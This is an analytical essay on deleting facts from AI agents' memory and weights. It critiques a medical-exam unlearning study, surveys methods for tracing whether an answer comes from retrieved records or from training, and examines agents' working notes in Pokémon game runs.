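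A map like this helps because deleting everything a record ever touched could destroy a lot of unrelated memory. But keeping the joint summary is safe only if someone rewrites it without the gout material. The secrets that Chen and colleagues planted survived in such summaries when nobody rewrote them. Wang and colleagues are also inconsistent about whether to keep the summary. Their formula removes every item in Dep(D_F), which would include the joint summary, but the software they describe keeps items that have another source.

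The weights come next. The researchers train the model to minimise

L = L_CE + λ_F · T² · KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ0).

The first term, L_CE, is the ordinary training error on questions the model should keep. The second measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set, p_θ, are from p_θ0, the predictions of an untrained model with random weights. Lowering L pushes the model towards uncertainty on the forget questions and towards correct answers on the others. λ_F sets the strength of this push, and T smooths the predictions before the comparison. Memory deletion happens first, so that the deleted answers cannot re-enter the model through its context during training.

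| Version of the agent | Forget set | Other test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Memory deletion only | 85.7% | 88.3% |
| Weight update only | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% |

Nearly all of the fall to 73% comes from the weight update, which lowered accuracy by 15 points on its own. Deleting the records as well lowered it by another 1.3 points, so leaving the answers in memory made almost no difference to the score once the weights had been updated.

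### Whether 73% counts as deletion

In their unlearning survey, Xu and colleagues judge removal by comparison with a model retrained without the data. The deleted questions would be new to such a model, so it would fail them no more often than similar ones. By that standard, the lowest forget-set score in the table, 73%, is not necessarily the best result. The jointly treated agent, which got that score, scored 92.5% on new questions, 19.5 points higher.

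The forget set may be somewhat harder than the test set, or the original agent may have scored 89.3% partly because it had trained on those questions, but neither seems enough to explain a gap of that size. The 73% is even below the 78.4% that the untouched model scored on MedQA with no memory. Wang and colleagues did not train a model without the 100 questions, so the exact score that deletion should produce is unknown, but their agent appears to have fallen below it.

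The training has taught the model to do badly on particular questions, which is closer to suppression than to deletion. The model may still have the medical knowledge and show it when someone words the question differently, or the training may have permanently damaged that knowledge. Wang and colleagues don't report either of two tests that would help tell these apart: rewording the questions, or briefly retraining the model on other medical text to see whether the answers return.

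The experiments with λ_F on MedMCQA also suggest that the final score depends on the settings. With values below 0.5, the model still answered 86% of the forget set. With values of 3 or more, its score fell to 64%, but its accuracy on other questions also fell sharply, to 66%. If the score measured how much knowledge was left after a removal, it should settle at the level for unseen questions and stay there.

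The method did better on a membership inference test, in which an attacker tries to tell from the model's prediction errors whether it trained on a given item. A score of 0.5 means the attacker is only guessing. The original agent scored 0.637, memory deletion alone lowered that to 0.621, and the joint method lowered it to 0.552. The test doesn't cover a simpler attack, though. Someone with a list of exam questions could look for the ones the agent gets wrong unusually often to work out which ones its operator had tried to erase.

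### Backflow

Wang and colleagues also argue for changing the weights because a deleted fact can return to memory by itself, which they call backflow. Suppose a user deletes an agent's record of the usual first treatment for gout. A week later someone asks about gout, the model answers from its weights, and the agent saves the conversation. The fact is now back in memory, in a new record that no deletion request covers. A fact can also move from memory into the weights if someone later trains the model on records that still contain it.

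The idea is plausible because agents ordinarily do each of these steps, but the evidence for it is thin. Wang and colleagues tested a working agent by storing question-and-answer pairs, deleting one and then searching for it. The search found the item every time before the deletion and never afterwards. This confirms that the old record stays out of the search results, but it doesn't measure how often an agent writes a deleted answer down again. For that, they refer to a diagnostic case study in their supplementary material, and they give no rate in the paper itself.

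The paper's own design also allows this problem. The blocklist holds the identifiers of deleted records, so it wouldn't catch a regenerated answer, which would arrive in a new record with a new identifier. Only the weight update could stop the agent from regenerating answers, but after the update the agent still answered 73% of the forget set correctly, so it could write most of the deleted answers back to memory.

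A proper test would search the store for new records that contain the answer, and it would need a control. Saleh and colleagues test deleted codes in a similar way, checking separately whether an agent reveals a deleted code, writes it back into memory, and produces it again in a new session. Their control is an agent that never received the code. Such a control is even more important with exam answers, because the model can produce them from its weights. An agent that had never stored the gout question would also save the answer after a conversation about gout. If it does so as often as the agent whose record was deleted, the answer comes from the weights and the deletion hasn't failed.

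There is firmer evidence for a related problem, which is that external memory can undo the effect of unlearning. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026), agents with such memory regained access to knowledge that unlearning had suppressed in the model.

### Problems with the study

Several of Wang and colleagues' figures don't fit together, and one of them bears on whether memory deletion has a small effect. In a comparison on MedMCQA, they kept the weights fixed and rebuilt the memory from scratch without the forget set. The agent then scored 72% on the deleted questions. The same model scored 84.7% on MedMCQA with no memory, and 88.3% on the forget set after simple deletion of the records. Removing records should not push an agent that far below its score without memory, unless the remaining entries mislead it or these questions were unusually hard. If the 72% is correct, thorough memory deletion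 matters a great deal, but the figure looks more like an error.

Another fault in the same comparison is that the accuracy figures for the joint method with 100 deleted items match those the researchers report elsewhere for 1,000 deleted items. Even the spread between runs is the same, though two of the columns have different names.

The text also departs from the tables:

- It credits a rival method, NPO, with the lowest forget-set score, 74%, and a collapse in general accuracy to 41.7%. The MedQA table gives NPO 90% and 88.3%. The sentence names no dataset, so the figures may belong to a different one.
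- It describes another method's privacy score of 0.717 as "scarcely better" than the original agent's 0.727. Higher is better on this scale, so that method did worse.
- The headline privacy gain of 24.8% is measured against that same method, the weakest in the table.
- It promises accuracy above 90% across the benchmarks, but reports 87% on MedReason.

The MedQA figures for memory deletion alone don't contradict anything else in the paper, and the joint method's scores in that comparison agree with the main results. But the memory-deletion figures are single averages from a paper with careless tables, so the size of the effect is uncertain and the 85.7% is best read as approximate.

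A larger problem is the choice of data. Wang and colleagues present their method as a way to remove private information, such as patients' records, but test it on public exam questions. A model has normally never trained on a particular patient's blood test, so deleting that record should work as it does for a door code. Exam questions test standard medicine, which the model already knows and nobody has a privacy interest in erasing. Making the model forget them raised its error rate on the forget set from about 11% to 27%, which is a drawback in a medical assistant.

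### Which facts a model is likely to know already

To predict what deletion will do in cases beyond the medical study, we need to know which facts a model has probably learned. The best-known evidence is several years old. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about such things as a person's occupation or a film's director, and compared ten models of the time. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

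Popular facts were much more likely to be in the weights. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly, one with 20 billion answered 16%, and the strongest version of GPT-3 answered 19%. Larger models improved mostly on the popular questions.

The researchers then gave each model a Wikipedia passage that a search had found for the question, which is similar to how an agent uses its records. For GPT-3, they counted how often the passage changed the outcome.

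| | Right without the passage | Wrong without the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the passage | 24% | 17% |
| Wrong with the passage | 10% | 49% |

These four groups show the effect of deleting all the passages. GPT-3 would still correctly answer the 24% of questions that it got right either way. It would lose the 17% that it got right only with a passage and regain the 10% that it got wrong only with one, usually because the search had fetched a passage without the answer. Overall accuracy would drop only from 41% to 34%. The losses would be mainly on questions about obscure subjects, because passages helped most there and added little or reduced accuracy on popular ones.

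A model that answers correctly without the passage may not have stored the fact. Mallen and colleagues found that models did well on questions about a subject's country even when the subject was obscure, probably by guessing from the name. Whether the model stored the fact or guesses it, the agent will still give the right answer after the record is deleted.

Newer models know far more. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested separately whether a model held a fact and whether it could recall it, which PopQA had measured together. To test whether a model held a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it supply the missing piece. To test recall, they asked questions without that text, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and the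 reverse, which band played its first gig at that club.

The strongest models held 95% to 98% of the facts. They were worse at recalling those facts, and a page's popularity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro held 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. Of the facts it held, it could directly recall 84.6% of those from the most popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the least popular. When the model could reason before answering, these recall figures rose to about 96% and 83%.

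This makes it easy to overestimate a deletion. If a user removes a note about an obscure band and the model then gets one quick question wrong, the weights may still hold the fact. The model may produce it if it reasons for longer or sees the right cue, which could be another note on the same band left in the store. A memory-off test should therefore run with reasoning switched on.

Duplication can also be partial. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, had GPT-5 and two small models write short texts about rivers, natural disasters and cars, then checked each statement against Wikipedia. For the most popular rivers, such as the Yangtze, Wikipedia supported 74% of GPT-5's statements. For little-known ones, such as the Pequonnock River in Connecticut, it supported 50%. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 58% and 25%. Some unsupported statements may have been true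 but missing from Wikipedia. Even so, an agent that loses its notes on a minor river could probably rewrite some of them correctly but would get a good deal wrong.

Wikipedia mostly covers fairly prominent facts, and models know much less outside it. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on about 791,000 obscure facts in Arabic and English. In each language, each model failed to show knowledge of 67% to 93% of the facts. Reasoning didn't help the models recall these facts, since at least 98.8% of the reasoning text they generated for them led to a wrong answer. This is compatible with Calderon and colleagues' results, in which reasoning mostly helped with facts that the weights already held.

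The models also lacked largely the same facts. For any two models from different families, 75% to 91% of the facts that at least one lacked were missing from both. Switching an agent to another of these models would therefore seldom recover an obscure fact once its record is gone.

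## A document the model may already have read: telling where an answer came from

Suppose an agent has saved an encyclopedia article about the Boeing 717, and a user asks how many engines the plane has. The agent fetches the article and answers "two". Most language models have trained on Wikipedia, so the weights may also hold this fact. As with Merkel's mother tongue, the reply doesn't show which source the model used. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named after this problem.

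The problem also affects published measurements. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 statements from a Wikipedia article, asked for a description of its subject, and split each reply into single facts. They counted a fact as contextual if the statements implied it, and as knowledge from the weights if they didn't. In their Boeing 717 example, the two engines count as contextual, while the capacity of 117 passengers, which the statements left out, counts as knowledge from the weights. By this method, about 70% of a typical reply came from the context. But a model that recited the engines from its weights would get the same score, and the models did produce similar facts when they had no statements. The 70% is therefore an upper limit on what they took from the context.

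Researchers have six better ways to trace an answer, but these don't all answer the same question.

### Which source the model used, and whether it needed the record

A tester may want to know which source the model used for a particular answer, or whether it could have given that answer without the record. These two questions are easy to confuse. Someone who reads their own phone number off a business card has used the card, but they would still know the number if they lost the card.

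| | The weights can supply the answer | The weights cannot supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The model copied the record | Deletion leaves the answer | Deletion removes the answer |
| The model answered from its weights | Deletion leaves the answer | Cannot happen |

The outcome depends only on the column. Once the record is gone, the agent can give the fact only if its weights or another record can supply it, regardless of how it answered while it had the record.

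Knowing which source the model used is still useful for other purposes. If an agent gives a wrong dose, its operator needs to know whether to correct a record or distrust the model.

### The fact's origin and date

The easiest test is to check whether the fact was public before training ended, which doesn't require running the model. A private fact that nobody has published can't have been in the training data, which is why planted secrets work so well. A fact that became public only after training ended can't have been there either, but the end date is difficult to find out.

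Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff for their models. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checked such dates with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, 200 on facts that became public in each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The models answered without documents. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy, with a high level for older facts, a decline, and a low level for recent ones. The measured limit of a model's knowledge is the first month at the low level.

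| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured limit | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |

Sol's limit is four months later than its stated cutoff. A tester who relied on the stated date would assume that Sol can't know a fact from April 2026, but Sol may well know it.

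A model may still know some things from after its measured limit. Haiku 4.5's score fell from 37.0% for January 2025 to 27.2% for February, when guessing would score 25%. But Anthropic gives February 2025 only as the limit of the model's reliable knowledge, and says that the training data run to July. In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked Sol for companies' quarterly earnings per share. It correctly answered 87% of questions about results disclosed before its decline began, and 31% of those about results disclosed after its measured limit. Answers within five cents or 10% counted as correct, so some of that 31% may be good estimates.

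The safe dividing line is the model's release date. As *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, most developers don't change a model's weights after release, although they may add newer facts to its standing instructions.

Whether a model could have learned a fact in training depends on when the fact became public, not on the date of the document that states it. An article edited last week may consist almost entirely of old facts. News can also come out before the event. Vietnam adopted a law redrawing its provinces on June 12, 2025, but the change took effect on July 1, so a model whose training ended in between could know about it. For facts that have been public for years, the date doesn't show whether the model learned them.

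### Asking with memory off

The memory-off test matters for deletion because it shows what the model can answer without the record. If the model correctly gives an answer too specific to guess, the weights hold the fact. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the fact is absent, because a model can hold a fact and not produce it.

In 2025, for example, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, and Bình Dương became part of Ho Chi Minh City. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old communes and wards belong to. Twenty models had learned of the reform, in that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation. When the question mentioned neither the reorganisation nor a date, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question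 raised six of the 20 to 100%.

A tester who asked only the plain question would conclude that most of these models had never learned of the change. If an agent had a record of the change, the tester would expect deleting the record to remove the new province from the agent's answers. The agent would go back to naming the old province, but it would name the new one again once a user put a date in the question.

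Strict scoring can also miss what a model knows. Asked the plain question, Claude Fable 5.1 named only the new province in 2% of its answers but mentioned it in 86%, usually after the old one.

Many agents receive today's date in their standing instructions, but putting it there seldom helped. Without reasoning, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave such an answer. A memory-off test should therefore include questions that state the date.

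Too strong a hint causes the opposite error. MiniMax-M3 had not passed the test for knowing about the reorganisation, but when the question mentioned it, the model went from 0% to 43% correct, probably by guessing a likely neighbour for the merger. When the question gave only the date, no model that had not passed the test scored above 8%. But the date led two models that did know about the reorganisation, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, to assign a new province to some wards that had stayed in the same one, and their accuracy on those wards fell by about 20 points. Phan and Nguyen noticed this only because they had also asked about places where nothing changed.

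A model may hold knowledge that repeated questioning doesn't bring out. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions, such as who a person's spouse is or which company made a product, and collected 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list and ranked the answers with a simple classifier, which they had trained to judge from the model's internal numbers whether an answer is correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it once.

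Deleting the record of a fact like that removes the fact for most purposes, but the model might still pick it out of the options in a multiple-choice question.

### Changing the fact in the record

A tester can also alter the record and see which version the model gives. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) did this with ATLAS, an earlier model trained to answer from retrieved text. They replaced the answer in the text with another of the same type, such as one city with another. These are some of ATLAS's answers when asked for the capital of Sweden.

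| What the text stated about 1634 | ATLAS's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden made Stockholm its capital | Stockholm | 0.84 |
| Sweden made Milan its capital | Milan | 0.95 |
| Swedes began to hear of Milan | Milan | 0.98 |
| Italy made Milan its capital | Stockholm | 0.64 |

To measure the effect across many questions, they calculated

Y = log [ P(substitute) / P(true answer) ]

with the original text and again with the altered text. If the model copies the text, Y rises sharply when the substitute goes in. If it relies on its weights, Y barely moves. ATLAS mostly copied, provided the text seemed relevant to the question.

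The result depends on the model's instructions. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave two newer models a document stating that the capital of France is Tokyo. The models answered "Tokyo" when told to rely on documents, but often answered "Paris" when warned that the document might be wrong. Changing the instruction switched the answer for at least 48% of the facts with one model and 78% with the other. Altering a document also makes it conflict with what the model learned in training, so the model's choice between Tokyo and Paris may not show how it answers when both sources agree on Paris.

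The test helps predict the effect of a deletion only when the agent doesn't repeat the false record. If the record reads "Milan" and the agent answers "Stockholm", the true answer must have come from the weights or from another record, and it will probably survive the deletion. If the agent answers "Milan", it copied the record, but it might still give the real capital after the record is deleted. ATLAS copied most of its answers from the text, but Farahani and Johansson had kept only questions that it answered correctly both with and without the text, so it would still have answered them correctly if the text had been deleted.

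### Searching the training text

Some developers publish their training data, so a tester can search it for the fact. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases the training text of its OLMo models. The tool finds the longest stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word among trillions of training tokens, and ranks the documents that contain them.

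A match shows that the model had a chance to learn the fact, but not that it did. Models missed more than 80% of the obscure questions that Mallen and colleagues asked, even though the questions were about subjects with Wikipedia pages, which the models had very likely trained on. A match also doesn't show whether the model took a particular answer from its weights or from the record.

A missing match also proves little, because the same fact can appear in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after changing the names of variables and functions. OLMoTrace did better than another method on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than that method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name had broken the exact match into short pieces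 that many documents share. An encyclopedia fact is just as easy to reword. The test also isn't available for most leading commercial models, because their developers keep the training data private.

### Reading the model's internal state

The numbers a model computes at each layer as it answers might carry some trace of the answer's source. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers called probes to find that trace. They needed examples where the source was certain, so they built a dataset, AttriWiki, in which the model has only one source available.

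Their software picks a name from a Wikipedia passage and prompts the model for it in three ways, without showing the passage. If the model gives the name even once, the software removes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. Otherwise, the software leaves the name in, so the model has to read it. The model then completes a sentence that calls for the name, and the software records the model's internal state.

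A simple probe scored about 0.92 at the first word of the answer and up to 0.96 at the end of the name, on passages it hadn't seen. These are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.66, so the wording was enough to identify the source of some answers but far from all. When an unrelated paragraph happened to contain the right answer, the simple probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54, which is close to guessing.

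In another check, Brink and colleagues used questions that the models had already answered correctly unaided, and supplied a paragraph containing the answer. The probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from the paragraph. If those paragraphs were memory records, an operator using this probe would conclude that those answers depended on memory. But deleting the records should change very few of the answers, because the models had already answered correctly without the paragraphs.

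The 87.1% is also less certain than the earlier scores. The probe learned from cases where the model had only one source, and nobody has an independent record of which source a model uses when it has both.

Yu and colleagues compared a model's internal state with and without a document in its context. They used 250 Wikipedia passages per model, treating the half from before March 2017 as text the model had trained on and the half from after February 2018 as unseen. A classifier then predicted each passage's group from the size and direction of the shift it caused in the internal state. Across nine models, the classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "seen" passage above a randomly chosen "unseen" one, ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5, and methods based on how predictable the text is reached 0.55 to 0.60.

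The labels are questionable, however. The nine models belong to the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, which came out years after 2018, and Brink and colleagues cite reports on the same three families as evidence that modern models train on Wikipedia. Unless the paper misstates the dates, many of the "unseen" passages were probably in the training data too, and the classifier may have learned to tell older articles from newer ones. It did well on a collection of books, with scores of 0.84 to 0.97, but no better than chance on another dataset, MIMIR. Yu and colleagues attribute that failure to how MIMIR separates seen from unseen text.

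Even with perfect labels, the method would detect only whether a model was trained on a document. Yu and colleagues state that it can't certify the source of any single answer. For deletion, it shows about as much as a search of the training text would, which is that the model may have learned the fact. Its advantage over a search is that it doesn't require the training data. Like Brink and colleagues' probes, however, it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that offer a model only as an online service don't normally give to outsiders.

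### Asking the model

A user who wonders where an answer came from will most likely ask the model. Afendulev and colleagues had a model read a one-sentence document, answer a factual question, and then report whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from its own knowledge ("knowledge").

As a model reads, it keeps intermediate results for every token in a cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again. The researchers altered this cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source. First they removed the part for the document, or replaced it with the part for a different document. None of the four models ever changed its report, although they could quote the replacement document when asked. Next the researchers left the document's part unchanged and replaced the part for the question and answer with one from another run, where the question and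 answer had the same wording but the document was different. The report then changed every time to match the other run.

So the models relied on a trace left over from answering, rather than rereading the document to see whether it supported the answer. That makes their reports more than after-the-fact guesses, but not necessarily accurate. The trace may record only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues leave this open and make no claim about accuracy in general. They also used a single wording of the source question, and analysed only runs in which the unaltered model had given the expected answer and report.

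The reports are a poor guide to deletion in any case. The researchers had first checked that each model knew the facts without the document. When the document stated that the capital of France is Paris, the models answered "Paris" and reported "context", although they would have given the same answer without it.

Asking the model whether it could have answered without the record is unlikely to work better, because models often give wrong answers about their own training. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the cutoff dates that models give for themselves. Claude 3 Opus gave a date in 2021, while Anthropic states August 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, nine months before the official date. Turning the memory off and repeating the original question takes little more effort than asking the model about itself.

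### Sorting ten memory entries

A tester can use the following procedure to predict what deletion will do. It relies on dates, the memory-off test and a trial deletion, and leaves out the probes and the self-reports because they show at best which source the model used.

1. Split each entry into single facts, and write questions whose answers are hard to guess.
2. Find out whether each fact has ever been public, and since when. If it never has, or if it became public only after the model's release, the weights can't hold it. One exception is a private fact from an old chat that the developer used for training.
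3. Turn memory and web search off, and ask about each fact 20 times in varied wording, with a date in half the questions and reasoning switched on. Ask similar questions about invented people and places to see how often a guess succeeds.
4. Delete the entry from a copy of the store, and ask again with all the other records in place.

A fact belongs under "delete and gone" if step 2 rules out the weights as its source and the agent does no better than guessing in step 4. It belongs under "delete and still known" if the model clearly beats guessing in step 3. If neither applies, the fact's status is unclear.

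In this invented example, the agent's model has a stated cutoff of April 2026 and came out in September 2026. The two score columns show the number of correct answers out of 20.

| Entry | Public since | Memory off | Trial deletion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office alarm code is 5093 | Never | 0 | 0 | Gone |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | Long ago | 20 | 20 | Still known |
| The budget for the January retreat is €18,450 | Never | 0 | 0 | Gone |
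| A supplier earned $1.37 a share last quarter | October 2026 | 0 | 0 | Gone |
| A competitor earned $2.06 a share in the first quarter | May 2026 | 0 | 0 | Unclear |
| Bình Dương is now part of Ho Chi Minh City | June 2025 | 10 | 10 | Still known |
| The user ran the 2023 Berlin marathon in 3:41:07 | September 2023 | 0 | 0 | Unclear |
| A certain small river is 43 km long | Long ago | 3 | 3 | Unclear |
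| The user's son has coeliac disease | Never | 0 | 0 | Gone |
| The user lives in Lyon | Never | 1 | 14 | Unclear |

The two earnings figures get the same scores but lead to different conclusions. The supplier published its results after the model's release, so the weights can't contain them. The competitor published in May, after the stated cutoff but before the release. The weights may contain its figure, since Li and colleagues found that models can know facts from that gap. Twenty wrong answers don't rule this out, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a model that gets the figure right up to 14% of the time.

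All ten correct answers about Bình Dương came from questions that included a date. The weights hold the new fact, but deletion will still change what users see, because the agent will go back to naming the old province when a question has no date.

The marathon time is personal but public, since the organisers publish the results. The model probably hasn't memorised one runner's time among tens of thousands, but the test can't rule this out. If the developer publishes the training data, searching it for the user's name and time would help show whether the model saw the time in training.

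The three correct answers about the river may be lucky guesses. Changing the recorded length in the copied store, say to 61 km, is a useful check. If the agent still sometimes answers 43 km, and no other record gives that length, the figure probably comes from the weights.

The entry about the user's son originally also said that he must avoid wheat, barley and rye. Any capable model has this information about coeliac disease in its weights, so step 1 separated it from the diagnosis, and only the diagnosis is in the table.

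The Lyon entry is unclear for a different reason. With memory off, the model named Lyon once in 20 tries, no more often than it did for an invented user. After the trial deletion, it named Lyon 14 times, because a note about the user's commute mentions a metro station there. If the user also deletes that note and the count falls back to about one, the entry moves to "gone".

These verdicts apply only to the model the tester used. If the operator moves the agent to a model released in 2027, the supplier's October results may be in the new weights, and the tester will have to check that entry again.

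## Notes that an agent writes while it works

An agent's working notes are harder to sort than a saved encyclopedia article, which has a known author, because the agent writes the notes itself. Some lines record what it found out during the task and others repeat what its model learned in training, usually with nothing to mark which is which. The two are easier to separate in video games, where a full log shows what had appeared on the screen by the time the agent wrote each line.

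### An item the game had not shown yet

*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, by the hobbyist qingze, describes a game of *Pokémon FireRed* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 played in July 2026. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, which started out blank. It could press buttons or overwrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the software replaced the conversation with a summary that the model had written. Its instructions were to trust only the screen and its notes, not what it remembered about Pokémon games.

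At turn 78, just after picking its first Pokémon, the model wrote in its notes that its rival would choose Charmander and challenge it to a battle. It also wrote that it would then go north to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel at the shop, and bring it back to Professor Oak. According to qingze, none of this had appeared in the game yet. The model didn't receive the parcel until turn 219, which was 141 turns later. The turn numbers aren't perfectly consistent, because a table in the same post dates the first battle with the rival to turn 72, but an error of a few turns would barely change the 141-turn gap.

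A name can get into an agent's notes from its instructions, from its environment (here, the game) or from the weights. If the log rules out the first two, the name must have come from the weights, because "Oak's Parcel" is too specific to be a guess. In that case, the model could have written the same plan again even if someone had erased the notes at turn 100. A planted secret, by contrast, can only have come from stored records.

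The test works only for entries that record something before it has appeared on the screen. Once the parcel had appeared, a note about it could have come from either the screen or training. The same is true of the rule that players can cross ledges only downwards. Fable 5 wrote that rule down after bumping into a ledge, walking along it and finding a gap, but it may well have already known it from training.

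An early entry can also be wrong. In another of qingze's runs, a smaller open model from Alibaba misidentified its location as Professor Oak's laboratory, although the Pokémon game it was playing starts somewhere else.

To use this test on an ordinary agent, a tester needs to know when the agent wrote each entry and what it had seen by then. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. That covers when the agent wrote the entry, but the tester would need the session's transcript to find out what the agent had seen.

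### The same set-up on a newer game

In a second post, qingze's *The Brave Wanderer*, the same model and software play *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a game that fans released in January 2026. The aim was to prevent the model from relying on a memorised walkthrough. Both runs lasted 2,000 turns.

| | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
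| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens the model generated | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

The model updated its notes about as often as before, but now the information had to come mainly from the screen. It listed dead ends and recorded that it could surf on light blue water but not on dark blue. These notes were much less useful than a walkthrough. At turn 456, the model stood in front of what it thought was a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team. At turn 1,570, it noted that a quest involved a chef at that Center, and at turn 1,968 it was still guessing how to get there. The location wasn't in its notes or its weights, so it could only find the Center again by exploring.

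Each of these is a single run by one person, and a repeat might go quite differently. qingze also describes the new game's opening maze as much harder, so familiarity isn't the only difference between the games. The new game wasn't wholly unfamiliar either, since it reuses a warehouse from FireRed, and the model recalled that the original had doors with passwords. The post doesn't give a training cutoff for Fable 5, so the claim that its training data included nothing about the game is based mainly on how new and obscure the game was.

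In a third run, on *Pokémon Crystal*, an official game with plenty of published guides, Fable 5 spent 763 turns and three fresh starts failing to cross one early route. According to the first post, this happened because the model remembers Crystal's story only in outline. It is equally possible that some maps are much harder than others for a model that sees only screenshots. The table therefore gives only a rough idea of what the weights contributed in FireRed.

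### Which notes helped in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares the notes that different Claude models write. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a test in which a model answers a series of questions by querying a database. Each question starts a new session, and only a folder of notes carries over. After each answer, the model receives the correct answer and can write notes for later sessions.

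Claude Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of unchecked guesses. Most of Claude Opus 5's entries contained a rule, the evidence for it, earlier answers and warnings about traps. A Korean account, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), reports that Opus 5's average score rose from 0.564 without notes to about 0.82 with them, and Opus 5.5's from 0.655 to 0.838.

Deleting all the notes should therefore lower Opus 5.5's score by a little over a fifth. Opus 5.5 scored higher than Opus 5 when neither had notes and about the same when both did, so the notes added only about 0.18 to its score, compared with about 0.26 for Opus 5.

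Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 both lost most of the benefit of having notes when Anthropic told them to record only their failures. Much of the benefit must have come from recording the answers and rules that had worked.

Some notes had little effect because the model never opened them. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes folder less than half the time before answering, and its score nearly doubled with instructions to read the notes first and test its explanations of earlier mistakes.

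Anthropic also had models play *Pokémon Red*, the game that FireRed remakes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one of the eight gym badges that mark progress. It had made a file for every battle, item and character, and the files kept going out of date. It once spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 had ten files and four badges. It left out its money and position, which the game displays anyway, and kept plans, routes and rules that it had tested.

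The comparison doesn't show that Fable 5 earned the extra badges because of better notes, since it is also a far stronger model and may have already known many of the routes, as it did in FireRed. Some of its "tested" rules also rest on very little evidence. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the rhythm of its button presses, succeeded once and recorded the new rhythm as the remedy, though the catch could easily have been luck.

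A wrong note can do more harm than a missing one. In one run, Claude recorded that a Pokémon Center lay east of a mountain when it lay to the west. Claude used the building as a landmark, so it believed it had already crossed the mountain. It went back to an earlier road three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran a process it calls dreaming, in which Claude reviews its notes between sessions and compares them with the transcripts. Claude found the error during this review and rewrote the note, and with the new version it reached the city.

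qingze had a worse case in an early run with a small model. It noted that every direction of movement failed, and then trusted that line over the screen for more than 1,800 turns, until qingze gave up on the run. Deleting the note would probably have helped.

### What can bring a deleted note back

For predicting the effect of a deletion, it matters less where a note came from than what could replace it.

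| What can restore the note | Example | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | A general method for a kind of puzzle | The model can work it out again |
| The environment | A summary of a file that still exists | The agent can read the file again |
| Nothing | An instruction the user gave once, or the result of a trial that nobody can repeat | Lost |

Fable 5's plan to fetch Oak's Parcel belongs in the first row, and Sonnet 3.7's records of the game's current state belong in the second. A note can also belong in two rows. For example, Anthropic's sample entry on date formats combines a public standard with one team's choice to use it.

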